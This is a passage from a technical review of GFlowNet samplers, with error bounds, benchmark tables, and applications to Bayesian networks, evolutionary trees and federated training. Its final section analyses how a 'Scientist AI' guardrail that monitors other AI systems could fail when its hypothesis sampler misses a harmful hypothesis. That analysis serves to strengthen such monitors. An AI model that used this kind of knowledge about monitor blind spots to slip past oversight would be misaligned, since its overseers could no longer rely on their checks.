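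The amount of added flow also measures the sampler's error. Lei and colleagues' bound for the modified loss depends on the total added flow divided by Z*. This ratio equals the average of each trajectory's added flow divided by its correct flow, taken over trajectories from the target, so we can estimate it from a sample. Suppose the sampler almost never produces 1 percent of the target's trajectories and the rest are balanced to within 0.05. A sample of 1,000 target trajectories would almost certainly include some of the missing ones, so the basic certificate would be vacuous. With c = 0.05, the added flow for each missing trajectory is 19.5 times its correct flow. The average is then 0.195, which gives an estimated limit on TV of 0.11.

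On a tree with three branches per state, this estimate stayed slightly above the true TV. On hypergrids it followed the measured error but was looser on the larger grid. Lei and colleagues recommend the estimate for evaluation, because it needs few samples, and the certificate for monitoring during training. However, the estimate uses only trajectories from the target. If half of a sampler's runs end at objects with almost no reward, and its Z is twice the true total reward, every trajectory in a typical target sample looks balanced. The estimated limit could then be near zero even though TV is 0.5.

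Reference flow also has a drawback in training. For B's trajectory with c = 0.5, the added flow is more than a million times the network's own flow. A small relative change in B's probability then hardly changes the modified loss, so B has almost no effect on training. Lei and colleagues avoid this by adjusting c after each batch, which spreads the response to a new mode over many updates. Each adjustment moves c 5 percent of the way toward the batch's largest log-imbalance. If B kept appearing, c would rise to about 13 within 60 batches, and by then B would have regained about half of its normal effect on the policy.

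Setting c by the median log-imbalance instead of the largest raised the L1 error on hypergrids of side 16 from 0.277 to 1.885. This fits the explanation above, because the median hardly changes when fewer than half of the trajectories are badly out of balance.

### Results on hypergrids and RNA sequences

Lei and colleagues compared their full method, Stable GFlowNets, with the standard losses, with Adaptive Teacher, and with subtrajectory balance (SubTB), which applies the balance condition to parts of trajectories. The table leaves out weighted DB, which failed on these four-dimensional hypergrids. The L1 error is twice the TV. In the RNA task, each sequence has 14 letters, and 8,967 sequences count as modes. All values are averages over five runs.

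| Method | L1 error, side 16 | L1 error, side 32 | RNA modes found in training | RNA modes in 100,000 final samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TB | 1.420 | 1.875 | 3,206 | 592 |
| FM | 0.847 | 1.875 | 2,807 | 554 |
| DB | 0.277 | 0.674 | 1,990 | 499 |
| SubTB | 0.270 | 0.682 | 3,357 | 620 |
| Adaptive Teacher | 0.295 | 0.747 | 5,397 | 605 |
| Stable GFlowNets | 0.276 | 0.663 | 3,483 | 704 |

TB did badly on the grids, although its worst-case bound is the one that doesn't depend on trajectory length. On the grid of side 16, a trajectory can have up to 61 steps, including the decision to stop. If every log-imbalance were at most 0.01, TV would be guaranteed to be at most 0.02 for TB and 0.70 for DB. But these guarantees assume a small loss everywhere, and they don't show which loss will become small in training. TB's error of 1.42 is about what a sampler would have if it covered only four or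 five of the grid's 16 high-reward corners. Its TB loss must have been large on the trajectories that lead to the other corners.

The differences among the best methods on the grids are less meaningful. Sampling noise alone would give a perfect sampler an error of about 0.2 on the smaller grid and about 0.6 on the larger one, which has around 65,000 high-reward cells. Most of the error of 0.663 for Stable GFlowNets and 0.674 for DB is therefore sampling noise. Dynamic programming over the million cells would have given the exact values.

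The grid comparison also gave the new method an advantage. Half of its training trajectories started from objects drawn from the true target, so it received examples from all 16 corners, while the other methods had to find the corners themselves. The version with the median rule also had these examples and still failed, so they weren't sufficient. But DB and SubTB, which didn't have them, did about as well as the new method, so the grid results are weak evidence for reference flow.

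The RNA task is a fairer test because its backward trajectories started from a buffer of sequences the method had already found. Stable GFlowNets had the most modes in the final samples, 704 compared with 620 for SubTB. Adaptive Teacher found far more modes during training, but its final sampler produced only 605 of them. DB, which was among the best on the grids, came last on both measures. Lei and colleagues attribute this to slow learning, which they think helped it explore the grids.

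In a longer run that combined Stable GFlowNets with Adaptive Teacher, training found 8,858 of the 8,967 modes using a number of samples equal to about 5 percent of the size of the space. This is an impressive search result, but it doesn't establish that the final sampler produces those sequences in the right proportions. Mode counts failed to show this in da Silva and colleagues' tests.

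## Applied studies: GFlowNets as samplers of Bayesian posteriors

A sampler that gets the proportions wrong can still be useful for finding good candidates, but in Bayesian inference the proportions are the result. Suppose two hypotheses each have a prior probability of 0.5, and the data have a probability of 0.002 under one and 0.006 under the other. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood, which gives 0.001 and 0.003, and divides both by their sum, so the posterior probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4. If we use the two products as rewards, the target distribution is this posterior. The total reward, Z*, is then the overall probability of the data, which statisticians call the evidence or marginal likelihood.

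*From topology learning to graph generation* (2026), a review of graph generation methods, describes this as the natural reward when the hypotheses are graphs. The trained policy can then quickly produce many plausible graphs instead of a single best guess.

### Causal graphs small enough to enumerate

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, trained a GFlowNet to sample such networks. The GFlowNet starts with no arrows, adds one at a time without closing a cycle, and may stop at any point. A network with k arrows therefore has k! trajectories, one for each order of adding them. The log-reward is a sum with one term per variable, and each term depends only on which variables have arrows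 into that variable. Adding an arrow changes just one term, so training needs little computation per step.

With five variables there are 29,281 possible networks, few enough to compute the exact posterior. The researchers generated 20 data sets of 100 observations each and compared the sampler with the exact answer on three kinds of features:

- whether there is an arrow from one variable to another
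- whether there is a directed path from one to the other
- whether one belongs to the other's Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that makes all the rest irrelevant for predicting it

The sampler's probabilities correlated strongly with the exact ones for all three.

This reward requires averaging the likelihood over all possible arrow strengths, which has a simple formula only for a few types of model. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, 2023) avoids the averaging by sampling the strengths too, after the network is complete. It repeats the five-variable test and reports the typical (root-mean-square) error in the feature probabilities.

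| Method | Arrows | Paths | Markov blankets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint GFlowNet | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| BCD Nets (variational inference) | 0.215 | 0.266 | 0.327 |
| VBG (GFlowNet for the graph, variational inference for the parameters) | 0.237 | 0.284 | 0.434 |
| Metropolis–Hastings MCMC | 0.357 | 0.368 | 0.341 |

The GFlowNet did far better than the alternatives. MCMC had a correlation of only 0.07 for arrows, so these chains would have been useless as a reference even on five variables.

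Each feature is an event, so the error in its probability can't exceed the total variation distance (TV). But TV can be much larger than all the feature errors. Suppose two unrelated arrows, A→B and C→D, each appear in the posterior with probability 1/2, independently. A sampler that includes both or neither, each with probability 1/2, gives every arrow, path and Markov blanket the correct probability, but its TV from the posterior is 0.5.

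The check on the arrow strengths was weaker. Deleu and colleagues measured how probable the sampled values were under the exact posterior. Always returning the single most probable values would score better than correct sampling, by 0.5 per parameter on average if the posterior is Gaussian, although they state that correct sampling gives the best score. The GFlowNet's good score therefore rules out wildly wrong values but not overconfidence.

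Newer benchmarks compare whole distributions. *gfnx* (2025), a software library for GFlowNets, includes a test on 20 data sets that measures both feature correlations and the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the exact posterior. Niu and colleagues computed the exact TV and Jensen–Shannon divergence for five-variable networks, with five runs per method, and used the results to show that their training objective was more reliable than an earlier one. These measures would detect the sampler that always includes both arrows or neither.

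### Larger networks and real data

With 20 variables there are about 10⁷² possible networks. According to da Silva Henrique and Mesquita, comparing directly with the target becomes infeasible above roughly 10¹⁰ objects, so researchers must rely on indirect checks.

One way to test a sampler is to compare its samples with the network that generated the data. By this measure, the 2022 sampler was competitive with other methods at both 20 and 50 variables. Its results varied more at 50, which Deleu and colleagues partly attribute to a neural network that didn't fit the balance conditions well. However, the true network is the wrong reference for a posterior, because a hundred observations usually leave many networks plausible and a good sampler should produce all of them.

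Their experiment with measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells illustrates the problem. The samples from BCD Nets differed from the network that biologists accept by 18.1 arrows on average, compared with 22.9 for the GFlowNet's samples. But BCD Nets produced only two distinct networks in 1,000 samples, while the GFlowNet produced many.

Results from another experiment on these proteins, with 5,400 measurements that included interventions, can be compared with exact arrow probabilities from earlier work. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen accepted arrow gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen absent one. The exact posterior scored 0.816, the GFlowNet 0.700 and MCMC 0.665. Correct arrow probabilities would have given the GFlowNet the same score as the exact posterior, so unless the data or scoring differed between the studies, its probabilities were noticeably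 wrong on this 11-variable problem.

The size of the data set may explain part of the difficulty. Suppose each observation favors one network over another by 5 percent. After 100 observations, the ratio of their rewards is about 130, but after 4,200 it is about 10⁸⁹. Deleu and colleagues found that larger data sets made the loss harder to fit, because adding one arrow could change the reward enormously.

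The 2023 study found the same pattern in the slope of log-probability against log-reward, which should be 1. With 20 variables and 100 observations, the slope was close to 1 across 1,000 samples. It was not close to 1 on 4,200 protein measurements, but it came closer on a random subset of 100. All the plotted points came from the sampler itself, so the two-object network that almost never produces B would also pass this check. Deleu and colleagues therefore conclude only that the approximation is accurate "at least around the modes it captures".

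For 61 genes, the models sampled by the GFlowNet had a negative log-likelihood of about 265,000 on new data, compared with 1,073,000 for the better of two MCMC methods (lower is better). On the proteins, MCMC did slightly better, with 25,780 compared with 26,790 for the GFlowNet. Good predictions don't show that the samples represent the posterior, because a few well-chosen networks could predict well without doing so.

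Even an exact posterior may not show which variable causes which. In 2026, Raykov and Veiga tested their training method on ten-variable networks, using a common score that gives A→B and B→A the same reward when the data can't distinguish them. They therefore don't treat the network that generated the data as a causal truth that the sampler should recover.

### Evolutionary trees

The hypotheses can also be family trees of species. In *PhyloGFN* (2023), the builder starts with one DNA sequence per species, repeatedly joins two groups under a common ancestor, and chooses the lengths of the two new branches. The reward is the likelihood of the sequences times a prior on the branch lengths. The eight test data sets had 27 to 64 sequences, and 27 sequences allow about 6 × 10³¹ tree shapes.

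The reference was MrBayes, an established MCMC program that estimates the logarithm of the evidence. A GFlowNet can estimate the evidence by averaging R(x) · P_B(τ)/P_F(τ) over its own trajectories and multiplying by the constant prior probability of a tree shape. On average, the logarithm of this estimate is at most the true log evidence, and it falls short if the sampler is inaccurate. The table shows the shortfall relative to MrBayes. It also shows the correlation between the sampler's log-probabilities and the log-posterior, both on probable trees and on trees altered by many random steps.

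| Data set | Shortfall in log-evidence | Correlation, probable trees | Correlation, altered trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS1 | 0.53 | 0.994 | 0.955 |
| DS2 | 1.33 | 0.930 | 0.919 |
| DS3 | 0.16 | 0.917 | 0.950 |
| DS4 | 1.77 | 0.942 | 0.966 |
| DS5 | 0.64 | 0.969 | 0.939 |
| DS6 | 6.61 | 0.993 | 0.934 |
| DS7 | 27.20 | 0.624 | 0.764 |
| DS8 | 4.88 | 0.978 | 0.901 |

A sampler can miss much of the posterior and still have a small shortfall. If it samples half of the posterior perfectly and never produces the other half, its shortfall is only log 2, or 0.69. Omitting 1 percent of the posterior gives a shortfall of 0.01, which is too small to detect here because the GFlowNet's estimates varied by at least 0.06 between repetitions and those of MrBayes by at least 0.18.

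Large shortfalls, however, don't necessarily mean that the tree shapes are wrong. A tree with 27 to 64 leaves has 51 to 125 branches, and small errors in their lengths add up. The GFlowNet in these tests could choose branch lengths only from a fixed set, and the researchers smoothed them afterwards. Later experiments with continuous lengths gave better results.

The correlations add some evidence that the sampler handles improbable trees as well as probable ones. VBPI-GNN, a competing method restricted to preselected tree shapes, matched MrBayes more closely on the marginal likelihood, but its correlation on the most altered trees was only 0.46 to 0.77. A high correlation doesn't establish that the probabilities are right, though, since the sampler's correlation on DS6 is 0.993 despite a shortfall of 6.61.

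### Combining separately trained samplers

When a data set is too large or too private to keep in one place, several clients can each train a GFlowNet on their own share. *Embarrassingly Parallel GFlowNets* (da Silva, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) shows how to combine them. With N clients, each client's reward is the likelihood of its own data multiplied by the prior's 1/N power, so the product of the rewards is the reward for the full posterior. A server then trains one more GFlowNet to match this product, using only the clients' policies, not their data.

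The clients' errors multiply as well. For client n and its own target π_n, consider the ratio P_F(τ) / [π_n(x) · P_B(τ)], which is 1 on every trajectory if the client's sampler is exact. Suppose it always lies between 1 − α_n and 1 + β_n. If the server's own training is perfect, the theorem states that

symmetric KL ≤ Σ over n of log [(1 + β_n)/(1 − α_n)].

The proof shows that the combined sampler's probability for x is proportional to π(x) times an average of products of the clients' ratios. Each product lies between the product of the lower limits and the product of the upper limits. The unknown normalizing constant appears in the two KL divergences with opposite signs, so it cancels in their sum.

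If each of five clients is accurate to within 5 percent on every trajectory, the bound is 0.50. The argument that gave TV ≤ tanh(D/4) for a single sampler also applies here, with D equal to the sum on the right. TV is therefore at most 0.12 for the combination, compared with 0.025 for one client.

The measured errors grew much less than this worst case allows. The table lists the L1 errors that da Silva and colleagues report, converted to TV.

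| Task | Objects | One sampler trained on the full reward | Combined sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-by-9 grid | 81 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| Bags of 8 items from 10 types | 24,310 | 0.050 | 0.065 |
| Sequences of up to 6 symbols | about 56,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0025 |

Some of the error on the bags is sampling noise, because a million draws from a perfect sampler could show a TV of up to about 0.06. In a test with the structure of a real posterior, five clients shared 2,500 DNA sites from seven species, which allow 10,395 rooted trees. The combined sampler had a TV of 0.044, and the clients averaged 0.042 on their own targets. With random noise added to four clients' rewards, the combined sampler was usually no worse than the least accurate client, because independent errors like these partly cancel. For the 543 Bayesian networks with four variables, the combined arrow and path probabilities closely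 matched the exact ones.

A small TV for every client doesn't guarantee a small TV for the combination, though. Suppose two clients have conflicting evidence about three hypotheses, and only hypothesis C is compatible with both clients' evidence.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1, exact | 0.99 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Client 2, exact | 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Combined, exact | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
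| Client 1, trained | almost 1 | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 |
| Combined, with the trained client 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00005 |

Client 1's sampler has a TV of 0.01 because it gives almost no probability to a hypothesis that should get 1 percent, but the combined sampler has a TV of 0.98. This is consistent with the theorem, since α for client 1 is almost 1, which makes the bound very large. Da Silva and colleagues note that earlier research on parallel MCMC found the same effect and called it catastrophic failure.

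Updating a sampler as new data arrive carries a similar risk. The bound in *Streaming Bayes GFlowNets*, by da Silva and colleagues, includes the errors in both estimates of Z and the old sampler's error, measured as a root-mean-square log-ratio averaged over the new posterior. Suppose a hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.001, but the sampler gives it one in a billion. The TV is 0.001. If new data then favor this hypothesis over the others by 1,000 to 1, its probability should rise to about 0.5, but the updated sampler gives it only one in a million, so the TV is now 0.5. If the data favored it by 10¹⁵ to 1, even the faulty sampler's update would give it nearly all the probability. This is consistent with the researchers' conclusion that old errors matter little when the new batch of data is large. They also discuss restarting from an earlier, more accurate sampler when the latest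 one is poor.

### The hypothesis sampler in a Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates probabilities but doesn't pursue goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail for other AI systems that act in the world. It would block an action if the probability of violating the safety specification exceeds a threshold under any plausible interpretation of that specification.

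The proposal uses this cautious rule because nobody can write a complete specification, which would have to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviors. Bengio and colleagues therefore accept something weaker than a full guarantee. They compare this with aviation, where the probability of catastrophic failure stays below one in a billion flight hours, but acknowledge that we are still far from quantifying AI risks so precisely.

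If a GFlowNet supplies the hypotheses for such a guardrail, a small average error isn't enough. Suppose an action is certain to cause harm if hypothesis H is true and is harmless otherwise. If the posterior probability of H is 0.01, so is the probability of harm. A sampler that never produces H but produces all other hypotheses in the right proportions has a TV of 0.01, lower than the combined sampler's for the seven species, yet it estimates the probability of harm as zero. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.001 would then allow the action when it should block it.

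If we knew the TV, the guardrail could still add it to the estimate as a safety margin, because the true probability of harm is at most the estimate plus the TV. But a TV of 0.01 would exceed the threshold by itself, so the guardrail would block every action. A threshold of one in a billion would require a TV below one in a billion. The KL from target to sampler is sensitive to the omission, but estimating it requires samples from the true posterior, as do the certificates described earlier.

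A common way to correct an inaccurate sampler is to reweight its samples. Each sampled hypothesis h gets a weight of π(h)/P(h), so hypotheses that appear too seldom count for more. The weighted average of harm then approaches

Σ over h with P(h) > 0 of π(h) · harm(h).

H isn't in this sum because its P(h) is zero, so the corrected estimate is still zero. Reweighting the other hypotheses can't supply what H predicts. In practice we know only the rewards and not Z*, so we divide by the total weight, which also hides the missing 1 percent. If we knew Z*, the average weight would be 0.99 instead of 1, which would show that something is missing but not what it is or whether it is dangerous.

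The result is hardly better if the sampler produces H once in a billion draws. Reweighting then gives H a weight of 10 million, which makes the estimate correct on average. But a million draws have only a 0.1 percent chance of including H, so the estimate is nearly always zero.

The proposal's rule about "any plausible interpretation" partly addresses this problem if we also apply it to hypotheses. The guardrail would then act on the worst plausible hypothesis instead of the average, and it could use the reward, rather than how often the sampler draws a hypothesis, to determine plausibility. Errors in the proportions would matter much less. If the sampler gave H a fifth of its correct probability, 1,500 draws would include it with 95 percent probability, and one appearance would be enough to block the action. But the rule doesn't help with a hypothesis that is never sampled. The relevant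 measure for this use is therefore the smallest ratio of P(h) to π(h) among the plausible hypotheses, which TV doesn't limit.

Drawing more samples from the same GFlowNet doesn't help if P(H) is zero, and training it longer on its own trajectories doesn't fix the coverage problem. Extra computation might be more useful in a separate search for dangerous hypotheses. For example, we could train a second GFlowNet whose reward is the original reward times the probability of harm under each hypothesis, plus a tiny constant to keep it positive. H would then have nearly all the reward, as long as the sum of the constants is small. The second GFlowNet might also fail to find H, but if it found H, the other hypotheses would no longer outweigh H by 99 to 1.
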